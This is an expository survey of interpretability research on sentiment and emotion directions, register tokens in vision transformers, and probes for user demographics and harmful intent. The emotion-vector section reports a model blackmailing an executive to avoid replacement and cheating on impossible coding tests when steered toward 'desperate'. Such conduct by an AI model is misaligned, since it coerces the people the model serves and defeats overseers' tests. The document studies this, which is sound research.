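In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, only to predict the next byte of text (roughly the next character). The network was *recurrent*, meaning it processed the bytes in order and updated a running state of 4,096 units. That state held all the information available to the network from earlier in the review.

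The researchers then trained a linear classifier on the state after the last byte of each film review and found that it relied almost entirely on one unit. A threshold on that unit classified IMDB reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. When the researchers fixed the unit at 1 or −1 during text generation, the network produced positive or negative reviews respectively, although some of the negative ones still contained positive sentences.

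The unit's value rose and fell over the course of a review, and Radford and colleagues called it "an online estimate of the local sentiment". The network did relatively worse on long documents than on single sentences, which they thought was probably because it focused on the last few sentences. Even the final state may therefore reflect the end of a review more than the whole.

There is less evidence that the network needs this unit. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that ablating it barely affects the network's ability to detect sentiment. This is consistent with the accuracy figures, which show that the other units add little to this one. That would also be true if the other units held a second copy of the same information.

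### Five methods of finding a direction

Tigges and colleagues studied GPT-2 small and several Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They wrote short reviews from a template, such as "I thought this movie was terrible, I hated it", followed by an unfinished conclusion that the model had to complete with a word like "great" or "awful". They recorded the activations at 55 adjectives, 31 positive and 24 negative, and used five methods to find a direction in each layer. Three of the methods use the positive and negative labels: the difference of means, logistic regression (the usual linear probe) and distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns its direction from the effects of patching. The other two work without labels. *K-means* sorts the activations into two clusters and takes the direction from one cluster's centre to the other's. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds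 the direction along which the activations vary most.

The researchers compared the five directions by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the similarity was 0.99 between logistic regression and the difference of means, and 0.87 between logistic regression and DAS. It was lowest between k-means and DAS, at 0.73, while a random direction had a similarity of at most 0.02 with any of the five. They interpret the five directions as noisy approximations of a single one. However, the template made agreement likely, because the adjectives were chosen to differ in sentiment and little else varied.

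The directions also tracked sentiment in other text. The researchers took the tokens with the most extreme values along each direction in a large sample of web pages and had GPT-4 label them. The sign of the value matched the label for 78% to 89% of these tokens, depending on the method.

Context also changed the values. In "You never fail. Don't doubt it", the words "fail" and "doubt" had negative values in the first layers of GPT-2 small and positive values in later layers. This reversal occurred in all 27 negation examples the researchers tried with the logistic regression direction. The early layers therefore encode the sentiment of the word, while the later layers encode something closer to the sentiment of the phrase.

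### Similar directions with unequal effects

Tigges and colleagues used directional patching in Pythia-1.4b to test whether the directions affect the model's answers. They applied it to the template and to phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of real film reviews with human labels. They kept the phrases that the model classified correctly and formed 460 pairs, each with two phrases of equal length and opposite sentiment. They then patched along each direction from one phrase of a pair to the other, one layer at a time.

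The table shows how far the patch moved the model's score toward the other answer, where 100% is the full distance, and how often the answer flipped. All the directions come from the template, and each row gives the best results across layers.

| Direction | Shift, template | Flips, template | Shift, real reviews | Flips, real reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 109.8% | 100.0% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
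| Logistic regression | 71.1% | 86.4% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| Difference of means | 73.9% | 81.8% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| K-means | 67.2% | 72.7% | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 62.7% | 72.7% | 17.8% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

On real reviews, DAS flipped the answer about three times as often as logistic regression. Part of this gap arises because a count of flips leaves out shifts too small to change the answer. If the model's score is $+d$ for one phrase and $-d$ for the other, a patch that covers a share $s$ of the distance between them leaves a score of $d(1-2s)$, which changes sign only when $s$ exceeds one half. DAS covered 47.0% of the distance on average, close to that threshold, so about half the answers flipped. Logistic regression covered 30.8% on average, and few of its patches reached the threshold. The average shift for DAS was about one and a half times as large as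 for logistic regression.

Simple geometry can account for a difference of that size. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two inputs' activations and $g$ the gradient of the model's score. If the score is roughly linear in the activation, patching along a unit vector $\hat v$ changes it by

$$(\Delta\cdot\hat v)\,(g\cdot\hat v)$$

The first factor is large if the inputs differ along $\hat v$, and the second is large if the score is sensitive to $\hat v$. A difference of means points along $\Delta$ and does not depend on $g$. DAS maximizes the product, which is largest when $\hat v$ points halfway between $\Delta$ and $g$.

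Suppose the halfway direction is about 30 degrees from $\Delta$ (a cosine of 0.87), so that $g$ is about 60 degrees from $\Delta$. With $\Delta$ and $g$ scaled to length one, patching along $\Delta$ changes the score by $\cos 60° \approx 0.5$, and patching along the halfway direction changes it by $0.87^2 \approx 0.76$. Two directions with a cosine of 0.87 can therefore differ in effect by a factor of about 1.5. The shifts on the template, 73.9% and 109.8%, have about the same ratio. This may be a coincidence, because the cosines come from GPT-2 small and the shifts from Pythia-1.4b.

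Tigges and colleagues warn that DAS can overfit. Simple overfitting to the template can't explain its advantage on real reviews, because it was not trained on them. But flips on real reviews fell to 49.0% when DAS used two dimensions instead of one, and to 39.4% when it used three. The extra dimensions seem to have captured details of the template that do not carry over to real reviews.

### How sentiment reaches a comma

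The next question was which tokens hold the sentiment the model uses. A transformer moves information between tokens with *attention heads*. At each position, a head gives every earlier token a weight and copies information from those with high weights. The simplest way to complete a review would be for heads at the last token to copy information directly from "terrible" and "hated".

In GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues found nine heads that do most of the work on the template, by two routes:

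1. Some heads at the final token copy sentiment directly from the adjective and the verb.
2. Other heads first copy it from those words to the word "movie" in the conclusion.
3. Later heads at the final token then copy it from "movie" as well.

"Movie" has no sentiment of its own, so the model is storing a summary of the preceding sentence at that word's position. The researchers call this the *summarization motif*. The indirect route through "movie" is minor in this short template, where patching the two main heads that write to that position changed the result by 7% and 4%.

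Pythia-2.8b showed a larger effect on stories about two people. In one, John hates parties and avoids them, Mary loves parties and joins them, and both receive an invitation to a gala. The model then has to complete "John feels very" with a word such as "nervous" or "excited". Attention heads at the second "John" and at "feels" drew mainly on the comma after "John hates parties", and less on the words before it. Later heads passed the result on to the end of the prompt.

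To compare the comma with the phrase, the researchers replaced the information that heads copy from each with information from a story in which the preferences were reversed. They held the attention weights fixed, since otherwise the model could have given the altered commas less weight. The score for the right answer over the wrong one changed as follows:

| Replaced part | Change in score |
|---|---|
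| Phrases and commas | −75% |
| Phrases only | −38% |
| Commas only | −37% |

The two partial effects add up to the full effect, as they would for an additive property. Fixing the attention weights makes this result more likely, because each head's output is then a weighted sum of what it copies from each token. The model might combine the two sources differently when its attention weights can change.

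The effect grew with distance. The researchers inserted irrelevant sentences, for example about John's red hat, after each stated preference. They then compared the effect of replacing the full stop at the end of the preference with the effect of replacing the words before it:

| Irrelevant tokens | Effect of full stops ÷ effect of phrases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

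If the two effects are also additive here, the share from the full stops rises from 22% to 53%. Tigges and colleagues suggest that summaries may matter even more in models that handle long texts, but 22 tokens is only about two short sentences, and they present the result as a first step.

### The effect on real reviews

The last experiment tested commas in the Stanford reviews. The researchers selected reviews that contained at least one comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Ablating the DAS sentiment direction at every token and in every layer lowered it to 62%. Ablating the direction only at commas lowered it by 18 points. With two possible answers, guessing gives 50%, so the losses as shares of above-chance accuracy are

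$$\frac{100-62}{100-50} = 76\%, \qquad \frac{18}{100-50} = 36\%$$

The commas account for 18 of the 38 points, nearly half of the direction's effect on accuracy. Ablating random directions at all tokens changed the results by less than 1%, which rules out general damage as the cause.

The commas account for a smaller share of the effect when it is measured by how far the right answer outscores the wrong one. That margin fell by 71% with ablation everywhere and by 18% with ablation at commas, which is only a quarter as much. The two measures can differ because accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so a small loss was enough to reverse the model's preference on reviews where it was weak.

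The researchers also replaced each comma's entire activation with the average over all commas. Accuracy fell by 19 points, only slightly more than when they removed the sentiment direction alone. Nearly all of what the model used from the commas for this task therefore lay along that direction. However, the researchers did not compare commas with an equal number of other neutral words, so these experiments do not show that punctuation has a special role.

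### Heat maps over words

If someone colours each token of a review by its activation along the sentiment direction, or by how much attention it receives, a comma may be as bright as the word "terrible". The colours correctly show where the model stores information, but a reader could easily think they show which parts of the text are negative. The sentiment stored at the comma came from elsewhere in the text.

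Methods that change the input measure something different from methods that patch activations. Changing "hates" to "loves" also changes the activation at the following comma, because the model computes it from the preceding words. The result of deleting "hates" therefore includes the word's effect through the comma. Deleting the comma might change little, since the model would recompute its activations and could gather the same information at another token. A comma that is as important as the phrase in a patching test could therefore seem unimportant in a deletion test.

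### Background patches in vision transformers

Image networks store information in a similar way. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) examined bright spots on plain background in attention maps. In DINOv2, a large image network, about 2% of patches had activation vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These patches were nearly identical to their neighbours, so the network could discard their content and lose little information.

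The researchers trained linear probes on the activation of a single patch, chosen at random from either the ordinary or the high-norm ones. For comparison, they also used the *class token*, an extra token that the network uses to summarize the picture. The probes had these accuracies:

| Probe | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
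| Type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Type of car | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |
| ImageNet category | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |

High-norm patches contained less information about their own position and much more about the subject of the picture, although the difference was small for the broad categories of ImageNet, a standard set of photographs. A patch of empty sky could therefore be one of the best patches for identifying the type of aircraft in a picture.

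Darcet and colleagues conclude that large networks reuse uninformative patches as storage. To prevent this, they trained networks with a few extra tokens, called *registers*, that do not correspond to any part of the image. The high-norm patches disappeared and the attention maps became smoother. With registers, a method that finds objects using DINOv2's features succeeded in 55.4% of the pictures in one collection, up from 35.3% without them. For another network, OpenCLIP, the figure fell from 38.8% to 37.1%.

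The position of these patches is largely arbitrary. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found that fewer than ten neurons in one layer of OpenCLIP were consistently very active at the high-norm patches. The researchers could move the bright spots anywhere in the picture, and even arrange them in the shape of a heart, by copying those neurons' peak activations to other patches and setting them to zero elsewhere. Moving the bright spots to an extra token outside the picture cleaned up the attention maps and left the network's accuracy on ImageNet unchanged at 76.4%, so two very different maps can accompany equally accurate classifications.

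Setting the neurons to zero everywhere lowered accuracy by about 20%, so the network needs the high-norm activations, though their location doesn't matter. Why it needs them is less clear. Jiang and colleagues report that a bias in the attention calculation can replace them, so the network may depend on having somewhere to direct surplus attention rather than on the information about the picture that probes can extract from these activations.

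Registers also do not fully solve the problem of locating evidence. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) points out that the class token of a network with registers can draw on them instead of on the patches. The attention map over the picture may then look clean but omit the part of the evidence that reaches the output through the registers. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) adds that registers may not be enough in larger networks and that global information still leaks into local patches.

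GPT-2 and Pythia process text in one direction, so a comma can summarize only what comes before it. In a vision transformer, however, every patch can receive information from the whole image, so a high-norm background patch can be far from what it describes.

### Sentiment and emotion in later models

Later studies of language models support the main findings but qualify some of them. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025) probed the layers of Llama models and found that information about positive or negative sentiment was most concentrated in the middle layers. The last token, where many researchers place their probes, was not consistently the most informative. This is expected if a model stores sentiment at several points in the text. In *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026) found that sentiment directions transfer well to new data, but that sentiment is only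 approximately linear.

A single line from negative to positive also leaves out most of what distinguishes one emotion from another. Tigges and colleagues suspected that their direction might split into more specific ones. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such directions in the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the most capable models at the time.

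They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, with instructions never to name the emotion. They averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If $\bar a_e$ is the average for emotion $e$ over all its stories, the *emotion vector* is

$$v_e = \bar a_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar a_{e'}$$

This is a difference of means, with all the emotions together as the comparison group. The researchers also removed the directions that accounted for half the variation in a set of neutral dialogues, to reduce the influence of unrelated features.

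The 171 emotion vectors differ most along a direction that resembles sentiment. It runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism, accounts for 26% of the variation, and has a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. The second direction accounts for 15% and corresponds roughly to intensity.

In one test, two versions of a message differed by a single digit. The user reports feeling great and free of pain after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of the painkiller Tylenol, and asks for help getting more. The larger dose is life-threatening, but no word in the message expresses fear. In the early layers, the two versions showed no clear difference at the digit. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the dangerous dose, especially just before the model's reply. The danger is a joint property of the number and the drug, neither of which is alarming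 by itself, so the model has to combine them before the vector can reflect the danger.

### A lasting state or the passage at hand

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the emotion vectors track a lasting mood, like a person's sadness after bad news, and found that they mostly follow the current passage. In a conversation, the vectors reflect the user's apparent emotion during the user's message and the tone of the reply during the reply.

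The change occurs before the reply begins. The researchers used eight messages in which the user's emotion differed from the one expected in the reply, such as a cheerful announcement of a dangerous plan. They measured the vectors at the end of the message, at the colon just before the reply, and over the first 20 tokens of the reply. Values at the colon correlated with those in the reply at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for values at the end of the message. Like the comma in the earlier study, the colon has no emotional content of its own, but here the activation relates to text the model has not yet produced.

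Some context does persist. In another test, a user says their marriage has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. Early layers showed little difference between the two versions during the description. In late layers, the "happy" vector stayed somewhat higher in the "good" version, and the gap widened sharply at the colon. When a text described two people with different emotions and later mentioned one of them again, the vector for that person's emotion became active again.

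These results are consistent with a model that looks up earlier information when it becomes relevant. A recurrent network such as the one from 2017 has to keep its estimate of sentiment in its state or lose it. A transformer can leave the information at an earlier token and retrieve it through attention, so it may behave consistently over a conversation without a constant activation.

The researchers also searched directly for a lasting state. They generated dialogues in which a character had a stated emotion and either expressed it, hid it, or talked about something else, then trained a probe to identify the emotion from the character's lines. The probe was right 76% of the time for hidden emotions and 39% of the time when the character discussed a neutral topic, compared with 6.7% for random guessing among the 15 possible emotions.

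Despite these figures, the researchers concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of the artificial dialogues rather than a character's underlying emotion. When they ran it on ordinary documents, its values were very low, and the passages where it was most active had little emotional content. Each dialogue also began with a description of the character's emotion, so the model could look it up at any later point instead of tracking it throughout. The model may still represent a lasting emotional state in a form that a linear probe does not detect.

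The emotion vectors affect the model's choices. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities and computed an Elo rating for each activity, as in chess. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the more positively a vector's activity correlated with the ratings without steering, the more steering with it tended to raise them ($r = 0.85$). This agreement is stronger evidence than steering alone because it connects the effects of steering to activations that occur without intervention.

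In a test of misconduct, an earlier version of the model played an office assistant that learns it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. It used blackmail in 22% of runs. Steering toward "desperate" raised this rate to 72%, and steering toward "calm" lowered it to 0%. Steering toward "happy" or "sad" also reduced blackmail, so a single sentiment direction would not have predicted these effects.

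In another experiment, the model had to write code to pass impossible tests. Steering it toward "desperate" made it cheat more often, sometimes with no sign of desperation in its written reasoning. A sentiment classifier reading the text would have missed the change in those cases.

In the blackmail test, the researchers steered the model by adding the "desperate" vector throughout the evaluation, whereas the vector's natural activity rises and falls from passage to passage. This imposed a lasting state of the kind that their own search had failed to find, so the size of the effect does not show how much a brief rise in "desperate" would change the model's behaviour.

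## A chatbot's estimate of its user's age and background

People often reveal things about themselves to a chatbot without stating them. Someone who asks about pension rules and mentions a grandson's graduation is probably an older adult. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) studies how language models infer a user's background from such cues and adapt their answers to it. Each cue may be weak, and the cues may be spread over many messages, so the user's age is a diffuse property of the conversation.

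A reader can check a sentiment label by reading the review, but can't reliably check an age label this way, because age is a fact about the writer, who may write in a way that is unusual for their age. Researchers who study age in faces or brain scans can usually look up the true value, while those who study chatbots have mostly used invented users.

### The dashboard study

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status inside Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chatbot now several generations old. According to Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, their data came from two language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, which played users with a given attribute. This produced 2,900 to 4,500 conversations per attribute. Each conversation's label was the attribute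 the model had been told to play.

The researchers trained two sets of linear probes on these conversations:

- For the *reading probes*, they added a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" after the conversation and took the activation at the end of that sentence. These probes had accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98.
- For the *control probes*, they took the activation at the end of the user's message and added nothing. These probes had accuracies of 0.91 to 0.96.

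The researchers steered the model toward an attribute value, such as "older adult", by adding a multiple of the probe's weight vector for that value to the activations in several layers.

The reading probes were more accurate, but the control probes were better for steering. The added sentence probably explains both results. It prompts the model to combine the evidence about age at one position, which makes age easier to read there. But the sentence is absent when the model answers a user, so a direction learned from it may partly represent that the model is about to name an age. The control probes learn from the position just before the reply, where the model has to prepare the information that will shape its answer.

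*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) cites the dashboard study as evidence that a chatbot gives fuller answers when it infers that the user is a man rather than a woman. In that study, Chen and colleagues displayed the probes' estimates beside the chat and let people change them. Participants liked seeing the estimates, which helped them notice biased answers and made them feel more in control.

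The forum post *Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it* describes a small later experiment that trained age probes for Llama-3.2-3B, a newer and smaller model, on 600 conversations from the same age data. Accuracy rose toward the middle of the model's 28 layers and then stayed high, reaching 95% for some probes.

### The same accuracy from wording alone

High accuracy on these conversations does not require a language model. Garg trained a linear classifier on counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters, and compared it with the published probes:

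| Attribute | Reading probe | Control probe | Wording alone | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.33 |

All the reading probes score within the classifier's margin of error, and all the control probes score below it. The classifier did about as well with only the invented user's messages, so the cues are in those messages and not in the chatbot's replies.

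Garg also tested whether the classifier had learned the style of the model that wrote the conversations. When it learned from GPT-3.5's conversations and classified Llama-2-Chat's, its accuracy was 0.76 to 0.90, from which Garg concludes that style is part of the cue. A comparison with classifiers trained on Llama-2-Chat's own conversations suggests that this part is modest:

| Attribute | Trained on Llama-2-Chat, tested on Llama-2-Chat | Trained on GPT-3.5, tested on Llama-2-Chat |
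|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.90 |

For gender, changing the source of the training data lowered the score by only one point. Most of the fall from 0.92 must come from Llama-2-Chat's conversations, which contain weaker cues to gender.

These results mean that the accuracy of the probes is not evidence that the model has an estimate of its user. Garg stresses that they do not rule one out either. Any estimate has to come from the text, so a good one could rely on the same words as the simple classifier. This does not affect the steering results, because a word count cannot predict how an answer changes when someone changes the activations.

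### Stereotypes and stated identity

A language model told to play an elderly user will probably write what it associates with elderly people. On text generated this way, a probe for age and a probe for age stereotypes would have the same accuracy. Checking the labels with another language model would not help much, because that model may share the stereotypes.

Neplenbroek and colleagues separated the two by writing the user's messages from templates. The user began some conversations with a statement such as "I am a 16-year-old" and others with a neutral greeting. Over the next six rounds, the user asked about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that were either neutral or stereotypical of some group. The researchers trained their probes only on the opening messages, which contained no stereotypes, and included "no information" as a possible answer.

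The experiments used Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. After conversations with stereotypically Asian content and no stated identity, the probe for Gemma predicted "Asian" 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. For Llama, the figure rose from 0% to 24.6%. So a conversation about miso soup can produce activations that resemble those from a conversation in which the user says they are Asian.

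When a stereotype conflicted with what the user had said, the probe for Llama gave the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. The probe for Gemma chose the stereotyped group more often than the stated one for several groups, including white and non-binary users.

These probes are better evidence than the original ones, but the mention of miso soup may activate a general association with Asia, which the probe would detect whether or not the model connects it to the user. Testing the probe on conversations in which the user describes a neighbour's favourite food would help show whether it detects this general association or the model's estimate of the user's background.

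The age probes for both Llama and Gemma also drifted toward "child" in neutral conversations with no stated age. A prediction of "child" may therefore reflect a default rather than any sign of youth.

### Changes during a conversation

A longer conversation can provide more evidence about a user, but it also puts more text after a fact the user stated early on. Neplenbroek and colleagues measured the effect of this distance with users who stated their group and then discussed neutral subjects. The probes stayed above 90% accuracy for Llama through all six rounds, but their accuracy on age fell to 67% for OLMo. The researchers also checked which age group each model rated as the most probable completion of the sentence about the user. All three models, including OLMo, still gave the right group the highest probability in about 90% of conversations. The fall in probe accuracy therefore overstates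 how much information about age OLMo had lost. That information may have remained in a form that the probe, trained only on opening messages, did not detect.

The forum post tested the age probe on 48 conversations, written by a language model, in which someone from another age group takes over after two messages. If the new user announced the change, the probe switched almost immediately. Otherwise it took up to two more turns on average. In one announced change, a mother takes over from her child and asks for dinosaur activities for a six-year-old. A probe that responded only to the subject should have trouble with this message, since the author had found that "I like dinosaurs and eating candy" activates the direction for "child". But there were only four conversations for each pair of age groups, and in many the subject changed along with the user.

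When asked directly for the user's age group, the model nearly always answered "child". Steering it toward the correct group made its answers more accurate. The author interprets this as helping the model use what it already encodes. But the experimenter had to know the correct group to choose the steering direction, so the steering may simply have supplied the answer.

Neplenbroek and colleagues also found that direct questions revealed little. After stereotypical conversations, at most 2% of answers to a question such as "What is my race?" named the stereotyped group. Indirect requests revealed more. After a conversation with stereotypically Asian content, Llama was asked for a story about a festival from the user's own culture and wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

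### Real conversations

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) replaced most of the invented users with about 27,000 real conversations and added about 31,000 adversarial prompts. They used versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 3 with seven to eight billion parameters. Nobody knew who the real users were, so the researchers used the model's own guesses as labels. They asked it multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes, including gender, education and income but not age, and averaged its answers over different orders of the options.

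Their method compresses the activation $h$ at the end of a conversation into a vector $v$ of 128 numbers. It then adds this vector to the activation $h_q$ of a second copy of the model, which sees only the question about the user:

$$v = A h, \qquad h_q' = h_q + B v$$

Training adjusts the matrices $A$ and $B$ so that the second copy gives the same answers as the first. The second copy can get information about the user only through $v$.

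The researchers also trained probes on artificial messages that began with an explicit cue about the user. They scored the probes by macro-F1, which averages a measure of accuracy across classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones. The probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar messages but only 0.39 to 0.43 on the natural conversations, where probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72. Holmov and colleagues conclude that explicit cues can produce different representations from those in ordinary conversation. But the researchers labelled the artificial messages by the inserted cue and the natural conversations by the model's own guess, so the gap is not entirely due to the conversations.

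Steering along the compressed vector changed Llama's answers about the user 78% of the time, compared with 21% for steering with the original activations and 13% for a random direction. The method was trained to change answers to these same questions, which gives it an advantage in this test. The steering also changed answers about other attributes 37% of the time, so it wasn't very selective.

A model's guesses about a user are suitable labels for studying what it infers, provided that they reflect its internal estimate. Whether they do is uncertain, because Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, found that a decoder trained on activations outperformed asking the model directly. The guesses also can't be used to check whether an inference is right.

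Real conversations with users of known ages would make that possible. The most useful would be from people who don't fit the stereotype, such as a seventy-year-old who asks about a new video game. If a probe identified their ages correctly more often than a classifier based on wording, the model would have to be doing more than matching typical words to typical users. Comparing children and grandparents who ask about the same playground would provide a similar test with the subject held fixed.

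Real data would also have realistic proportions of each age group. The four groups in the dashboard data are about equally common. Suppose instead that 2% of users are children, and that a probe detects 98% of them and mistakes 1% of everyone else for children. The share of users labelled "child" who really are children would then be

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{0.02 \times 0.98 + 0.98 \times 0.01} = \frac{2}{3}$$

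Even with a probe as accurate as the published ones, a third of the users the chatbot treated as children would be adolescents or adults.

### Effects on the answers

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) measured how cues about the user change film recommendations. It used 50 sets of matched dialogues. Within a set, the dialogues differed in whether the user's messages contained cues to a group, and every dialogue ended with a request for five films. Cues suggesting a child changed the recommendations in all five models tested, but cues suggesting an adult changed them in only two.

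For each pair of dialogues, the researchers computed the difference between the activations at the last token with and without the cues. They divided its length by the length of the activation for the request alone:

$$s = \frac{\lVert a_{\text{cued}} - a_{\text{neutral}} \rVert}{\lVert a_{\text{request}} \rVert}$$

They used only layers that activation patching had shown to carry the cue's effect. With child cues, the correlation between $s$ and the change in the films' plots was 0.39 to 0.71, depending on the model. The correlation between $s$ and the change in the share of films associated with children was 0.48 to 0.80. The correlations were mostly weaker for cues to older adults.

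The length of the difference does not show what it represents. A dialogue about playground games might lead to children's films because the model infers that the user is young, or because the two subjects are related. A parent could have written the same messages. The matched dialogues keep the general topic constant, but their cues include foods, hobbies and cultural references, so the subject matter still changes.

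*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of indicating the same kind of user to seven models. The results were highly correlated overall, but they varied enough between cues to change conclusions about bias. Cues to a specific person can also affect a model's behavior. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues) found that models including Claude Sonnet 5 can be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when they infer that the user is a recognized AI researcher. The evidence for that inference is sometimes in one place, because some coding tools put the user's email address directly into the model's input.

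When Yan and colleagues combined cues to two attributes, such as age and gender, the difference in activations was roughly the sum of the differences each cue produced alone, but the change in the list of films was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the separate changes. Part of this gap may arise because the list has only five places, so two cues that would each replace the same film can replace it only once.

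They also used directional ablation to remove a cue's average direction while the model wrote its answer. This could suppress the cue's influence, often more effectively than telling the model to ignore demographics. That instruction sometimes increased stereotyping. Whether ablation left the influence of a second cue intact depended on the model and the attribute.

Neplenbroek and colleagues, who steered with their probes' weights, had a harder time removing an unwanted inference. Steering toward the group a user had stated worked well, even after a conversation full of conflicting stereotypes. When the user hadn't stated a group, they steered toward "no information", and the answers to indirect questions generally mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. The probe was trained on greetings without a stated identity as its examples of "no information", so its direction may represent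 only that the user hasn't stated an identity, and steering with it may leave the model's inferences in place.

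## Harmful intent and high stakes in conversations

Usually only the user knows what they intend to do with an answer, whereas someone could in principle look up the user's age. The request itself is a poor guide to intent. For example, a nurse and a poisoner may both ask how much of a heart drug is fatal. The nurse may mention a patient and a prescription, while the poisoner may ask whether a doctor would notice. Both conversations contain the drug's name, so the evidence about intent has to come from the surrounding text.

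Harmless requests that look dangerous are common in technical fields. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tests probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its test data include harmless lookalikes, such as a question about how hackers exploited a software flaw in a famous data breach.

High stakes are a separate property from harmful intent. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) calls an interaction high-stakes if the text indicates that it might lead to significant harm. A patient who describes chest pain to a chatbot is in a high-stakes conversation but intends no harm.

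### How researchers label intent and stakes

A transcript does not contain the user's intent, so a label for intent records either someone's judgement of the text or a choice made when the text was written. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, used labels of the second kind for requests about chemical weapons. A language model split a written policy into separate rules. The researchers combined each rule with an invented persona and a situation, and had a model write one harmful and one harmless request for each combination. Each label records which kind of request the model was told to write, so a request written to be harmful would keep that label even if an ordinary chemist might also send it.

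The harmless examples also include chemistry questions from real chat logs, kept only if they passed as innocent in both a language model check and a manual check. This filtering makes the labels more reliable but removes the ambiguous questions that would be hardest for a monitor to classify.

McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each text from 1 to 10 and report its confidence in the rating. They discarded texts rated 4 to 7 and texts with low-confidence ratings. To check the labels, they rated 20 texts from each of six test sets themselves, with two people per text. The raters agreed with GPT-4o on high or low stakes 87% of the time and with each other 78% of the time. Agreement was lowest for a set of prompts that often require cultural background knowledge, at 75% with GPT-4o and 58% between raters.

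These figures are for fairly clear cases, because the researchers had removed examples from the middle of the scale. The researchers acknowledge that a probe could score well by learning how GPT-4o rates stakes, since GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data. Some stakes depend on facts outside the text. A request for a stock price is routine in most settings but can have serious consequences if a trading firm acts on the answer.

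### From token scores to one score

Let $s_t = w\cdot a_t$ be a linear probe's score for token $t$. The rule for pooling these scores determines how much a single striking word can affect the overall score. McKenzie and colleagues compared six rules.

Their differences are easiest to see with two texts of 100 tokens each. In text A, one token near the middle scores 5 and the rest score 0. In text B, every token scores 0.5.

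| Rule | Formula for $n$ tokens | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | $s_n$ | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t s_t$ | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Maximum | $\max_t s_t$ | 5 | 0.5 |
| Maximum of rolling means | $\max_i \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=i}^{i+T-1} s_t$ | 0.5 for $T=10$ | 0.5 |
| Softmax-weighted | $\sum_t \frac{e^{s_t/\varphi}}{\sum_u e^{s_u/\varphi}}\, s_t$ | 3.0 for $\varphi=1$ | 0.5 |
| Learned attention | $\sum_t \frac{e^{q\cdot a_t}}{\sum_u e^{q\cdot a_u}}\,(v\cdot a_t)$ | depends on $q$ | 0.5 |

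The pooling rule can reverse how the same probe ranks two texts. The mean ranks text B first, the maximum ranks text A first, and a rolling mean over 10 tokens ties them.

The softmax rule gives more weight to tokens with higher scores, and its temperature $\varphi$ controls how much more. At $\varphi = 1$, the high-scoring token in text A gets 60% of the weight, and the text scores 3.0. At $\varphi = 5$, the setting McKenzie and colleagues used, that token gets less than 3%, and the text scores 0.13. The two texts tie at a temperature of about 2.1.

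In a learned-attention probe, one trained vector, $v$, scores each token, and another, $q$, sets its weight. The probe can therefore give a high weight to a phrase that lowers the overall score, which the softmax rule cannot do.

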